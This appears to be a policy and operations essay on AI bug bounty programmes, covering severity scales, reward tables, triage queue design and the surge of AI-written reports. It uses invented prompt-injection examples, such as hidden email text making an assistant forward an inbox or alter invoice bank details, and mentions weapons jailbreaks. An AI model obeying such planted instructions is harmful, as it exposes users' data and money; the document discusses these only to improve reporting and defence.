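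The grid has no separate axis for ease of repetition. A technique that attackers can easily repeat puts more users at risk, so Google's panel could count it under impact, but someone has to estimate how far the attack would spread. The panel could also pay more for an unusually clever or severe flaw, pay less if the attack needed unusual behaviour from the user, or give one reward for several closely related reports.

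### Microsoft's and Anthropic's scales

In August 2023, Microsoft extended its existing severity scale to AI systems instead of starting a new one. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) describes an update to the company's "bug bar", its internal standard for rating flaws, adding categories for flaws that come from the use of AI.

Microsoft rates prompt injection by what the attacker can do and whether the victim has to click on anything. It rates attacks that extract information from a model by how confidential the information is. Stealing a confidential model is rated critical, reconstructing confidential records from a model's training data is important, and finding out only that a particular record was in that data is moderate. All three are low if the information is public. Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, whereas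 Google's 2023 criteria accepted some cases.

This method's advantage is that it gives a prompt injection and a database flaw the same kind of label. Microsoft says in its scale for online services that it always prioritises fixing important and critical issues, so staff know what priority to give a critical prompt injection. But the criteria listed for AI flaws don't include the number of victims, although staff also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit.

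Microsoft doesn't rate content problems, so they have no place in that order. To decide whether to investigate one, staff consider how detailed the model's answer was and whether the information is available elsewhere. But if a chatbot gives someone usable instructions for a nerve agent, the report is labelled "in scope", and no one can tell from that label whether to deal with it before a moderate data leak.

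Anthropic has drafted a scale for one kind of content problem, jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Staff score a jailbreak on four axes:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique

The combined score gives a level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools is automatically level 0. Staff can raise the final level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

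Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw first would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be at level 0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. A jailbreak's severity rating can therefore go out of date quickly, and a report that has waited in a queue for months may need a new rating.

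These axes cover much of what CVSS leaves out, but a company couldn't use them directly to set rewards. If a jailbreak took months of specialist work and only a trusted reporter knows about it, it scores 0 for how easily attackers could obtain it. That score makes sense for judging urgency but would be a poor basis for payment, because a company should want to hear about such a technique before attackers discover it.

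Resilient Cyber calls the four axes a solid foundation but points out that they don't cover what a jailbroken model can reach. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The article also warns against every AI company having its own scale, and suggests that an independent body such as OWASP should maintain a common one. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the worry about incompatible scales is reasonable. A single company can have the same problem if it uses CVSS for ordinary bugs and a different scale for jailbreaks.

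### How a minor report can overtake a serious one

Suppose a company that sells an email assistant has one queue for security reports and another for AI reports. Each queue has its own triage staff, who rank its reports correctly. One product team fixes the flaws from both queues. It can fix one flaw a week and takes the top report from each queue in turn.

The table shows four invented reports, with ratings from Google's grid.

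| Report | Place in its own queue | Probability | Impact | Place on a common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email makes the assistant forward the inbox | AI, first | High | High | 1 |
| Hidden text in a shared document makes the assistant change the bank details on an invoice | AI, second | Medium | High | 2 |
| The sign-in page reveals whether an email address has an account | Security, first | High | Low | 3 |
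| Someone who has the victim's laptop can see an old profile photo | Security, second | Low | Low | 4 |

If the team starts with the AI queue, it fixes the inbox attack in week one, the sign-in page in week two and the invoice attack in week three. If it starts with the security queue, it doesn't fix the invoice attack until week four, after both minor reports, and customers could be sending money to a thief in the meantime.

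Both triage teams ranked their own reports correctly, but "first in the queue" means something different in each queue, and the product team can't see the difference. With a common scale, the product team would fix the invoice attack in week two.

The company could get this benefit with separate queues if both triage teams rated their reports on the same grid before passing them on. The teams would need to check now and then that they use the grid in the same way, for example by separately rating the same ten old reports and comparing the results. Otherwise, the security team might rate a report "high" that the AI team would rate "medium".

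If each queue had its own engineers, a common scale wouldn't change the order in which they fixed flaws. Managers would still see from it that one team had two serious flaws waiting while the other was working on trivial ones.

### Comparing unlike harms

All four reports concern harm to the assistant's users or their contacts. Suppose the company also receives a report of a jailbreak that produces working instructions for making a poison. Its impact is high, and the probability that someone will use it to kill is low. Google's grid sets the reward for that combination at $1,337, the same as for the sign-in page, though few people would consider the two equally important.

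The company could add a fourth level for catastrophic harm, but someone would have to decide how far above the others it should be. For example, staff might estimate that the jailbreak has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to 100 deaths, or 0.01 expected deaths. Even if they trusted that estimate, they would have to compare it with harms such as the certain exposure of 50,000 people's private emails. No severity formula can settle this, because people can agree on every number and still disagree about which harm matters more.

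The company can at least make the judgement once and write it down. It could choose a few past reports of different kinds, have security and safety staff agree on how to rank them, and ask triage staff to place new reports among them. The ranking would still be open to dispute, but it wouldn't depend on which team read a report first.

### One reward table for Google's AI reports

Google introduced a single reward table for AI reports in October 2025, with three product tiers, according to SecurityWeek. The flagship tier includes Gemini and the AI features in Google Search and core Workspace applications, such as Gmail. The standard tier includes AI Studio and the coding agent Jules, and the third tier covers most other AI features in Google's products.

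Google pays up to $20,000 for reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 if the product is in the standard tier. Reports of sensitive data theft earn up to $15,000 in either of these tiers and up to $10,000 in the lowest. A bonus for report quality and novelty can raise the top reward to $30,000.

Google pays much less for other categories. It pays at most $5,000 for stealing a model or for an attack that helps with phishing, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. The lowest reward is $100, for blocking other users' access to a standard product, according to VPNHub. Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model as critical, the same as its worst prompt injections, whereas Google's reward for it is a quarter of the reward for its top category. Researchers will probably treat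 rewards as severity ratings when they choose what to look for, even though the two are different.

The published amounts depend on the type of attack and the product, so probability is no longer a separate factor. The product tier is a rough substitute for the number of users at risk, but it could overstate that number for a little-used feature of a flagship product.

Google says its single panel will pay "the highest reward possible across the abuse and security tables". The researcher whose hidden email makes Gmail's assistant forward an inbox might report it as data theft, for which the maximum is $15,000. If the panel decides the assistant also took an unauthorised action on the victim's account, it can use the $20,000 category instead. She doesn't lose money by choosing the wrong label, so she can just describe what happened.

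The rule probably doesn't help with reports that could fall under either the AI programme or another Google programme. A flaw in an AI feature of Chrome, for example, might still be worth more under one programme's rules than the other's.

### Two reward scales at OpenAI

OpenAI has kept separate rewards for its two programmes. The safety programme offered up to $7,500 when it launched in March 2026, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

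The security programme pays far more. Abdullahi reported in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* that OpenAI raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. In November 2026 it kept that limit for exceptional critical flaws but raised the ranges below it. Pogorelec reports that other critical flaws in core products, such as ChatGPT and Codex, now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. For medium, high and critical flaws, the midpoints of the reward ranges more than quadrupled on average. With bonuses for good reports and loyalty, the maximum payment is $172,000. In its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, OpenAI presents these as increases for the Security Bug Bounty.

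Typical payments were much closer together at first. Quinn found that the safety programme had paid an average of $500 for its first two flaws, while the security programme had averaged $590.95 over three months. Two payments are weak evidence of what a programme usually pays, and very few people receive the maximum reward. But the increases in November have probably widened the gap for ordinary reports too.

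This gap gives reporters a reason to recast their findings. The researcher with the hidden email can earn at most $7,500 by reporting a hijacked agent to the safety programme, but up to $30,000 if she can present the same attack as a critical failure of access control in ChatGPT. So she might lead with a missing permission check and mention the hidden text only in passing. Security staff would then start with the code, and the people who understand the model would see the report later than they should.

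Her version may be honest. It is often unclear whether the cause is a missing permission check or a model that follows the wrong instructions, and the rules are open to interpretation. Quinn lists access to data beyond a user's permissions among the flaws that the safety programme rewards, but OpenAI directs such reports to the security programme. A researcher could easily make the same mistake, or claim to have made it.

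Moving a critical report from the security programme to the safety programme cuts its maximum reward by three-quarters, so rerouting can lead to disputes about money. OpenAI says it reroutes reports according to "scope and ownership". Ownership presumably refers to which team is responsible for the problem, not how much harm the flaw could cause. Two equally dangerous flaws could therefore earn very different amounts because different teams have to fix them.

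OpenAI's rules have long left such decisions to the company. Its 2024 bounty rules used a standard list of ratings published by Bugcrowd as a starting point, but allowed OpenAI to change the priority and reward at its "sole discretion". OpenAI promised researchers a detailed explanation if it downgraded an issue. A similar promise for rerouted reports would help, although an explanation is unlikely to satisfy a researcher who has lost the chance to earn $22,500.

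Paying the higher of the possible rewards, as Google does, would remove most of the dispute. It would also cost more, and OpenAI may have good reasons to pay less for safety flaws, for example if researchers can find them more quickly. OpenAI could still use one panel and guarantee that rerouting a report never reduces its reward. Researchers would then have less to gain from arguing about the label, though they would still have a reason to try the security programme first.

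There is a gap in the other direction for some jailbreaks. OpenAI's GPT-5 campaign offered $25,000 for a universal biological jailbreak, more than three times the public safety programme's maximum. A researcher who finds one therefore has a good reason not to report it until she gets into a private campaign. In a later version of its biological programme, OpenAI accepts applications on a rolling basis, which should shorten the wait. Participants must still sign a non-disclosure agreement, and only certain models are in scope.

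### Criticism of narrow scope and unexplained decisions

The essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* (2026) argues that the programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too narrow, and that AI companies should pay for any flaw that could cause substantial harm, unless the user is plainly to blame. At a minimum, this would include jailbreaks that give substantial help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some of these, but mostly through programmes that require an application or invitation, and Google's AI programme doesn't pay for them.

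The companies have given reasons for these limits. OpenAI said in 2024 that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It wanted people to report them through a form so its researchers could use them to improve the model. Google said its programme was mainly meant to encourage reports of security and abuse issues and to provide "timely, valuable rewards". Microsoft calls content harm an emerging area and says its standards are still developing.

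OpenAI's reason is a good one for treating a jailbreak differently from a login bug, but a less convincing one for not paying, since OpenAI has offered $25,000 for a jailbreak it may not be able to fix directly. The private campaigns suggest that the bigger obstacle is the work of judging an open-ended stream of submissions, which they limit by using fixed questions and a list of approved participants. A public programme could use fixed questions too, but it would have to publish them or give them to anyone who asked, and some may be dangerous in themselves.

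The essay also objects that researchers can't see which reports OpenAI has accepted or rejected, or why. When it was published, OpenAI had paid rewards for six flaws through the safety programme, and the recent average payment was $250, the minimum. The essay gives robust products as the most likely explanation, but also considers whether too few people know about the programme or OpenAI interprets the rules strictly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right from the number of rewards alone. They would need to know how many people submitted reports and why OpenAI rejected the ones it did.

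Even the published rules can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's announcement gives a 50% threshold, but the safety programme's own rules, quoted in the essay, are more flexible. Under these rules, OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher shows that the result wasn't a fluke. Someone with a dangerous attack that works one time in ten might qualify under the rules, but would probably give up after reading the announcement.

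The essay recommends publishing real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the reasons for each decision and the amounts paid. This would be fairly easy for flaws that a company has already fixed, but a useful example of a jailbreak that still works could also teach people how to use it. A company could leave out the prompt and publish only the type of harm, success rate, severity rating and payment. That would be enough for a researcher to judge whether her own finding was worth reporting.

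## Sharing or splitting the queue and the triage staff

A company can set separate rules and rewards for AI reports and still have the same people read all reports in one queue, or it can give AI reports their own staff. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, supports either choice, depending mostly on how much the reports differ in how long they take to handle.

### Why sharing a queue usually helps

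Suppose a company has two triagers. Each receives an average of four reports a day and can handle an average of five, but both arrivals and handling times are random. Three reports may arrive within an hour, and one may take all day. These figures, like those in the examples below, are illustrative.

If each triager has a separate queue, a report takes an average of 1 / (5 − 4) = 1 day from arrival to decision. If the same two triagers share one queue, it takes 0.2 / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.56 days, where 0.2 is the average handling time in days and 0.8 is the share of the time that each triager is busy. Handling time is the same in both cases, but the average wait falls from 0.8 days to 0.36.

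With separate queues, one triager sometimes has nothing to do while reports wait for the other, which can't happen with a shared queue. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) describes how sharing reduces both customers' waiting time and staff's idle time. It also points out that waiting grows much faster than workload as staff approach full capacity. If each triager received 4.5 reports a day instead of 4, the average time from a report's arrival to the end of its triage would double to 2 days with separate queues and rise to 1.05 days with a shared one.

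Specialists could make up for the loss by working faster. To match the shared queue's 0.56 days, each specialist would have to handle 5.8 reports a day instead of 5, which is 16% more. In this model the required increase in speed is ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time that general staff would be busy. It is never more than 25%, and it falls to 9% when general staff would be busy 90% of the time.

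A 16% gain in speed seems achievable for AI reports. Someone who already has a test harness and recognises common injection techniques might check a hidden-text attack in half the time a general triager needs. But both triagers have to become 16% faster, and the one who handles login bugs may gain nothing from no longer seeing AI reports. Login bug reports would then still take 1 day each, and the AI specialist would have to handle 13 reports a day to keep the average across both queues at 0.56 days. A much smaller gain would shorten the wait for people reporting AI vulnerabilities, but everyone else would wait longer than with a shared queue.

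Triage staff may be more useful if they specialise in a product rather than in AI generally. Splunk, which makes software for analysing logs, argues that "product knowledge turns general AI reasoning into useful security work" in triage. Someone who knows how an email assistant checks permissions could be faster at triaging both prompt injections and ordinary bugs in it. That would be a reason to divide staff by product, with each group handling every kind of report about its product.

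### Why mixing short and long cases hurts

The analysis so far has assumed that all reports have the same range of handling times. Abuse reports often take much longer than ordinary bug reports because staff have to investigate attackers' methods and existing defences. A long case delays every report behind it in the queue.

In this example, the whole triage team acts as a single server, working on one report at a time. Reports arrive at random, with an average of 6 ordinary reports and 0.5 abuse reports a day. Each ordinary report takes exactly 0.05 days to handle, and each abuse report takes exactly 1 day. Ordinary reports take up 30% of the team's time and abuse reports 50%, so the team is busy 80% of the time.

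The Pollaczek-Khinchine formula gives the average wait before work starts on a report in a first-come queue:

W = (λ₁s₁² + λ₂s₂²) / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the numbers of ordinary and abuse reports per day, s₁ and s₂ are their handling times, and ρ is the share of time the team is busy. The result is (6 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 1²) / (2 × 0.2), or 1.29 days, for both kinds of report.

The formula squares the handling times because a long case delays other reports in two ways. A new report is more likely to arrive while the team is working on a long case, and it then has longer to wait. In this example, there is a 50% chance that the team is in the middle of an abuse report, with half a day left on average. Abuse reports make up only one in 13 arrivals, but they account for 97% of the formula's numerator. An ordinary report that takes about 25 minutes to handle therefore waits more than one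 eight-hour working day.

The company could give 40% of its capacity to ordinary reports and 60% to abuse reports, or it could keep one queue and take the shortest cases first, without interrupting a case that staff have already started. The table compares the average waits in days.

| Arrangement | Ordinary reports | Abuse reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One queue, first come first served | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
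| Two queues, with 40% of capacity for ordinary reports | 0.19 | 4.17 | 0.49 |
| One queue, short cases first | 0.37 | 1.84 | 0.48 |
| One queue, abuse reports first | 2.58 | 0.52 | 2.42 |

Splitting the team cuts the wait for ordinary reports by 85% but more than triples it for abuse reports. Each report also takes longer to handle, because 60% of the team needs 1.67 days for an abuse report that the whole team could finish in one. Taking short cases first gives almost the same average wait as splitting, and abuse reports wait less than half as long as they do when the team is split. A dedicated queue for abuse reports can therefore leave the people who send them worse off, even if it greatly improves the company's average response time.

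If ordinary reports got 35% of capacity instead of 40%, they would wait 0.43 days and abuse reports would wait 2.56 days, both longer than in one queue with short cases first. The waits in the table are also optimistic because they assume fixed handling times. If the times within each kind of report varied as widely as in the example with two triagers, every wait in the table would double.

### What the research says about pooling

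Researchers have studied this trade-off mainly in call centres and hospitals. In *Partitioning Customers into Service Groups*, Whitt (1999) weighed the economies of scale in a larger group against the benefit of separating short jobs from long ones, as supermarkets do with express lines. He stressed that managers need to know how much handling times vary as well as their average.

The main example in *To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers* (van Dijk and van der Sluis, 2008) has two agents, one taking 50 one-minute calls an hour and the other taking five ten-minute calls. Callers wait an average of 4.55 minutes with separate queues and 6.15 minutes with a shared queue. The nine out of ten callers with short calls wait an average of only 2.5 minutes when the queues are separate.

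Sharing did better when call lengths were more similar or teams were larger. For two agents with equal workloads and fixed call lengths, it reliably cut the average wait only if long calls were no more than about five times as long as short ones. When long calls were ten times as long and agents were busy 90% of the time, sharing needed about 20 agents in each group to match separate queues. Few companies are likely to have 20 people triaging AI reports, so the results for small teams seem more relevant.

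Cao, He and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Partition for Multi-Type Queueing System*, proved that there is no upper limit to how much a well-chosen split can improve on a single first-come, first-served queue. In the extreme cases, a few very slow jobs in the single queue block many quick ones. They also proved that when a manager can choose both the split and the capacity of each queue, the best split groups jobs by expected handling time.

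This is a problem for an AI-only queue, because AI reports can take very different amounts of time to check. A hidden instruction that makes an assistant forward an inbox may take an hour to confirm with a test harness, while a jailbreak that produces partial instructions for a weapon may need a chemist and several days. An ordinary bug deep in a payment system could also take days. Separate queues for quick checks and long investigations would follow Cao and colleagues' result more closely, and both would contain AI reports.

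Staff don't know exactly how long a report will take when it arrives, and its type is only a clue. *One at a Time?* (2026), a paper on how emergency doctors choose patients, reviews work by Argon and Ziya on setting priorities when such clues are unreliable. A triager could spend five minutes on each new report before putting it in the short or long queue. At six or seven reports a day, this adds about half an hour of work, which is worth it if it shortens the wait for ordinary reports by most of a day.

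### Letting staff help with the other queue

Companies can choose an arrangement between full sharing and complete separation. In van Dijk and van der Sluis's example, the average wait fell to 4.11 minutes when each agent took the other's calls whenever their own queue was empty, and to 3.92 minutes when only short calls could move to the other agent. In the best arrangement they found, agents also gave priority to short calls once three were waiting, and the average wait was 2.95 minutes. Long calls waited 10 minutes under that arrangement, compared with 25 in separate queues.

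For AI reports, this would mean that specialists take quick ordinary bugs when they have nothing else to do, while general staff don't take long abuse investigations. The opposite arrangement is more disruptive, though it sounds fairer, because a general triager who picks up a three-day investigation is unavailable for other reports until it is finished.

The Dutch motoring association ANWB used a time limit to decide when its four regional call centres should share calls. When the centres worked separately, they answered 73% of calls within 30 seconds. Passing calls to another region as soon as they had to wait raised this to 98%, but 60% of callers then spoke to someone who knew less about their region. When calls moved only after 28 seconds, the centres still answered 96% within 30 seconds and sent only 20% to another region. A company could similarly reserve AI reports for specialists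 for two days, then let general staff take any still waiting.

Every priority rule makes someone wait longer. *M/G/c Queueing Systems with Multiple Customer Classes* (Federgruen and Groenevelt, 1988) worked out which combinations of waiting times a manager can reach by changing the priorities. *Pooling is not the answer* (2009) found that favouring short jobs gives the lowest overall average wait, but that a carefully chosen rule favouring long jobs can slightly reduce the waits for both kinds compared with full sharing. The paper's abstract describes this second result as more theoretical than practical.

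### What the models leave out

These models minimise the average wait but do not account for urgency. Taking short cases first is a bad rule if a long case involves an attack that is already stealing money from people's bank accounts. In the table above, putting abuse reports first cuts their wait to about half a day but makes ordinary reports wait over two and a half days. A company could reasonably accept that for a few critical cases, so staff need to check severity briefly before applying any rule about length.

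The models also assume that triagers work at a constant speed. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013) studied a Californian emergency department that stopped using a shared queue in August 2008. Before the change, patients got a doctor only when a bed became free. Afterwards, each patient had a named doctor from the first assessment, and each doctor managed a separate group of beds.

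Waits became shorter after the change, although pooling theory predicts longer ones. The published version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* reports that the average length of stay fell by 17% and the average wait by 9%, relative to a control group. Song and colleagues think doctors worked faster because they could see which patients were waiting for them and could speed up their care. With a shared queue, doctors had a reason to slow down near the end of a shift, since a colleague would take the next patient.

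Triagers are in a similar position. They may have ten reports open, several of them waiting for a reply from the reporter or an engineer, and chasing those replies can save more time than working faster. But the hospital didn't divide its patients by type of illness, so its results don't support a separate queue for AI. A company could try the same approach by assigning each new report to a named triager, whatever its subject. It would lose some of the benefit of sharing, and one hospital is weak evidence that the gains would outweigh that loss.

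Specialists learn more about one type of report because they see more of them. At 0.5 abuse reports a day, a company receives about 125 in a year of 250 working days. If five people share them, each sees 25, which may not be enough to learn how sellers of fake reviews work. One specialist would see all 125, but when she is away, nobody handles that queue unless general staff know enough to take over.

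A specialist who reads instructions for violence every day could also burn out, as could general staff who mostly disprove false reports. Computing reports that Daniel Stenberg, who created the data transfer tool curl, found the "never-ending slop" exhausting. If people leave, the remaining triagers have less spare capacity and, by the formulas, waits grow quickly.

Closed reports can also come back, as when Meta closed the WhatsApp researchers' report as not applicable and had to return to it months later. If one in ten reports returned once, each triager in the first example would receive 4.4 cases a day instead of 4, and the average time per case with separate queues would rise from 1 day to 1.67. A specialist who works faster but closes more valid reports by mistake could easily make the queue longer.

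### AI-written reports as a load on triage

Report volume is unlikely to stay the same in 2026. Ellis, who helped build the triage queues at Bugcrowd, describes a conference talk in which Joe Miller said that submissions to Microsoft's queue had increased tenfold to around 10,000 a month. The share with "nothing to fix" had peaked at 42% and then fallen to 24%, but an engineer still needed at least an hour to establish that a reported issue didn't exist.

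At those rates, Microsoft's staff spend at least 2,400 hours a month on reports that lead to no fix, full-time work for about 15 people. With a tenth of the volume, even the peak rate of 42% would have meant 420 hours. Similarly, HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that the third quarter of 2026 was the company's busiest ever, although the proportion of useful reports was improving.

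Obvious junk takes little effort to close, and Ellis thinks the reports that take up staff time are the plausible ones that turn out to be wrong. Bugcrowd designed its queues so that staff would almost never dismiss a real flaw, which meant giving every plausible report the benefit of the doubt. Ellis still defends that principle. A false alarm wastes an hour, while a missed flaw leaves the product open to attack and may discourage a good researcher from reporting the next one.

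Smaller companies have the same problem. The software company Elastic has historically received 600 to 850 reports a year through its bounty programme, and saw a huge increase in AI-generated reports in the first half of 2026. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports that they close as informative or not applicable.

A few of these reports can overwhelm a team, as the earlier example shows. With its original workload, the team had 20% of its time free, or 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day. The next table shows the average waits in days if the team also starts receiving AI-written reports of ordinary bugs, all of them plausible but false, that each take an hour to disprove.

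| Arrangement | One false report a day | Two false reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| One queue, first come first served | 3.54 for all reports | Backlog grows without limit |
| Two queues, with 40% of capacity for ordinary reports | Ordinary backlog grows without limit, abuse reports wait 4.17 | Ordinary backlog grows faster, abuse reports still wait 4.17 |
| One queue, ordinary reports first | Ordinary reports wait 0.46, abuse reports 6.15 | Ordinary reports wait 0.55, abuse backlog grows without limit |

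Taking short cases first was the best compromise before the flood of false reports, but it now leaves abuse reports waiting indefinitely. The false reports look like ordinary bugs, so staff keep putting them ahead of the abuse reports. Separate capacity protects the abuse reports completely, but the backlog of ordinary reports grows.

That protection works only if the false reports stay out of the separate queue for abuse reports. If people labelled them as AI reports, or if they described invented jailbreaks, one extra report a day would be enough to overload that queue. The protection also depends on managers keeping the specialists on abuse reports. A manager with hundreds of unread bug reports will be tempted to move the specialists onto those, and the two queues would then share staff again in practice.

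Research on overloaded queues gives some support for separation. *Chasing Tails* (2026) simulated customers who decide whether a queue is worth joining. In one set of simulations, shared queues always did better when demand was within capacity, but separate queues did better in 13 of 18 cases when demand exceeded capacity by 5% or more. Too many customers joined the shared queues despite the long waits. This result may not apply to vulnerability reports, because bounty reporters usually can't see how long the queue is, and someone who submits AI-written reports by the hundred may not care.

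According to Cao and colleagues, Hu and Benjaafar proved in *Partitioning of Servers in Queueing Systems During Rush Hour* that giving each type of customer its own servers is best when a sudden rush of arrivals is followed by few or none. This result could apply to a three-week spike like Bugcrowd's in March 2026, but not to a volume that keeps rising.

Reports also queue after triage, while they wait to be fixed. HackerOne (2026) found that its customers' backlog of valid, unresolved findings had grown by 131% over two years, even though they were fixing critical flaws faster. If the engineers who fix flaws are the bottleneck, a faster AI triage team will mostly move reports from one queue to the next.

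### Google's freeze of open-source reports

Google's open-source programme, launched in 2022, covers software such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. In March 2026, Google warned of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports" to the programme (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some reports described imaginary ways to trigger a flaw. Others found real coding mistakes that had little effect on security, such as mistakes in code that never runs. Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain flaws in less important projects.

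These measures evidently weren't enough, and on 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities (flaws in the open-source software itself) through the programme. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, notes that reports from before that date are unaffected and that Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

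Separation helped Google limit the closure. The programme still accepts reports of supply-chain problems, such as tampering with how the software is built and distributed. The Cloud VRP may still accept reports of flaws in some repositories that affect Google Cloud products, and the AI VRP stayed open. With a single programme, Google could have excluded one type of product in the rules, but it would have had to explain the exclusion to every reporter and keep rejecting the reports that arrived anyway.

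It is less clear whether separation contained the workload. Google asks researchers to send their findings to its other programmes or to Patch Rewards, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Some of the false reports will presumably go there too. An automated reporter can relabel a flaw with almost no effort, and may try the AI programme if the code has anything to do with a model. Google doesn't publish which triage staff its programmes share, so outsiders can't tell whether the freeze gave the people reading AI reports any more time.

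The strain seems to go beyond one programme. GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused version of Android, says that vulnerabilities found by AI inside and outside Google have "completely overwhelmed" Google and are affecting how it handles Android fixes. GrapheneOS is an outside observer, and its complaint includes real flaws found by Google's own tools. If it is right, separate intake channels would not have solved the problem, because the same teams would still have to fix the flaws reported through each channel.

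The freeze also turns away valid reports, so it contains the overload only in a narrow sense. Other organisations have made the same trade-off. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared programme for open-source software, paused new submissions because of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek. Curl suspended its paid bounty in January 2026, and the software company Nextcloud paused its own in April.

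### GitHub's public and invitation-only programmes

GitHub, the code-hosting company, divided its programme by the reporter's track record. In July 2026, it announced a permanent invitation-only programme alongside the public one, in response to a growing queue (Cassell, 2026, *Next chapter*). Invited researchers get higher rewards, faster responses and closer contact with GitHub's security engineers.

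A researcher qualifies for the invitation-only programme with one critical, two high-, four medium- or seven low-severity findings. GitHub applies the new rewards to reports made on or after 27 July 2026.

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

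The public programme now also has a minimum Signal, a HackerOne score based on how a researcher's past reports turned out. People below the minimum can make up to four initial submissions while they build a record. This helps against a new account that tries to send hundreds of AI-written reports, but it would help less against someone who opens many accounts.

The large difference in rewards could delay some reports. Someone who has found two critical flaws and has no record would earn $10,000 for each in the public programme. If she reports one and waits for an invitation before reporting the other, she earns at least $30,000 for the second, but that flaw stays open while she waits.

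GitHub had already tightened its general rules. In an earlier post, it accepted the use of AI tools but required a working proof of concept with every report. It also said that minor findings that led to a code or documentation fix would earn merchandise instead of money, and that researchers with good submissions would get faster responses as low-quality reports declined. GitHub made the July announcement because the queue was still growing, which suggests that tighter rules weren't enough by themselves. The split may work better, but the announcement only describes what GitHub expects from it.

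### Sorting by record and sorting by subject

GitHub's and Google's approaches deal with different problems. Triage staff can use a reporter's record to help judge whether a report is likely to be true. The report's subject is more useful for deciding who should read it, and sometimes for estimating how long that will take.

A report's subject is a poor guide to whether it is valid. In the first year of Google's AI bounties, AI reports proved useful about as often as the other reports Google received. A separate queue for AI reports would therefore have had roughly the same proportion of reports that led nowhere as the main queue.

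Suppose a company has 100 unread reports, and its one triager needs an hour to read each. Established researchers sent 20 of them, of which 12 are valid, and newcomers sent 80, of which 8 are valid. If the triager reads the reports in random order, the first 20 hours will turn up about four valid ones. Starting with the established researchers' reports will turn up 12 in the same time. The newcomers' reports wait an average of about 50 hours to be read in random order, and about 60 if the established researchers' reports go first. The extra wait is fairly short because the established researchers sent only 20 reports. It would be much longer if they kept sending new reports that always went first.

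Eight of the 20 valid reports still come from newcomers, and one of those might be the most serious. Ellis accepts limits on less established researchers as a way to buy time but calls them "a bandaid at best", since a real flaw is a risk no matter who found it. Ellis would put more effort into educating researchers, improving their tools and fixing triage. Ellis's objection applies more strongly to refusing reports than to reading them later. GitHub does both, since it caps the number of submissions from people without a record.

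Sorting reports by the reporter's track record could be especially hard on people who report AI flaws, many of whom are academics or ordinary users with no history on HackerOne. They also face less settled scope rules. GitHub, for example, holds users responsible for prompt injection through content they chose to give an AI tool, even if the instructions were hidden, because it regards that choice as a decision to trust the content. A researcher used to OpenAI's rules might well expect such a report to be in scope.

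GitHub closes reports in its known ineligible categories as "not applicable", which can lower the reporter's Signal. If it treats these prompt injections the same way, someone who misunderstands the rule could use up all four initial submissions on accurate reports of a real behaviour. Closing such reports as "informative", or moving them without a penalty, would avoid treating a disagreement about scope as carelessness.

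Both kinds of sorting can work in one queue. Staff could use the reporter's record to decide how soon to take a five-minute first look, and the report's subject to decide who investigates further. They could also reserve a fixed share of first looks, perhaps one in four, for people without a record, so that a steady supply of reports from established researchers couldn't delay a newcomer's report indefinitely.

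## Evidence on whether separate channels speed up handling

No company or researcher appears to have published handling times for AI reports before and after a separate channel opened, or compared handling times between separate and shared channels. Companies mostly publish how many reports they received and how much they paid, and some promise to reply within a set time. The closest evidence to a direct comparison is from a bounty platform that switched from general reports to AI reports. The AI reports took longer, but there are several reasons to doubt that the switch was the cause.

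### huntr's switch to AI reports

huntr is a platform that pays people who find flaws in open-source software on GitHub, and also pays maintainers who fix them. After the company Protect AI bought it in mid-2023, huntr became a programme for AI and machine-learning projects only. Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Poster*, found that the AI reports took an average of 85.7 days to get through review. They compared these with general reports from huntr and HackerOne, using data from Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports*. At least 51% of the general reports got through within two weeks, but only about 2% of the AI reports did. Maintainers fixed 99.7% of the flaws in other projects and 50.5% of those in AI projects.

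The dedicated programme may look worse partly because the two sets of reports probably became public in different ways. Ayala and colleagues note that outsiders can't see a reported flaw until the maintainers provide a fix. A general report that a maintainer ignored for two years would therefore probably be missing from the earlier data. Such omissions would push the fix rate towards 100% and make handling look faster. Many of the AI flaws, by contrast, became public without a fix.

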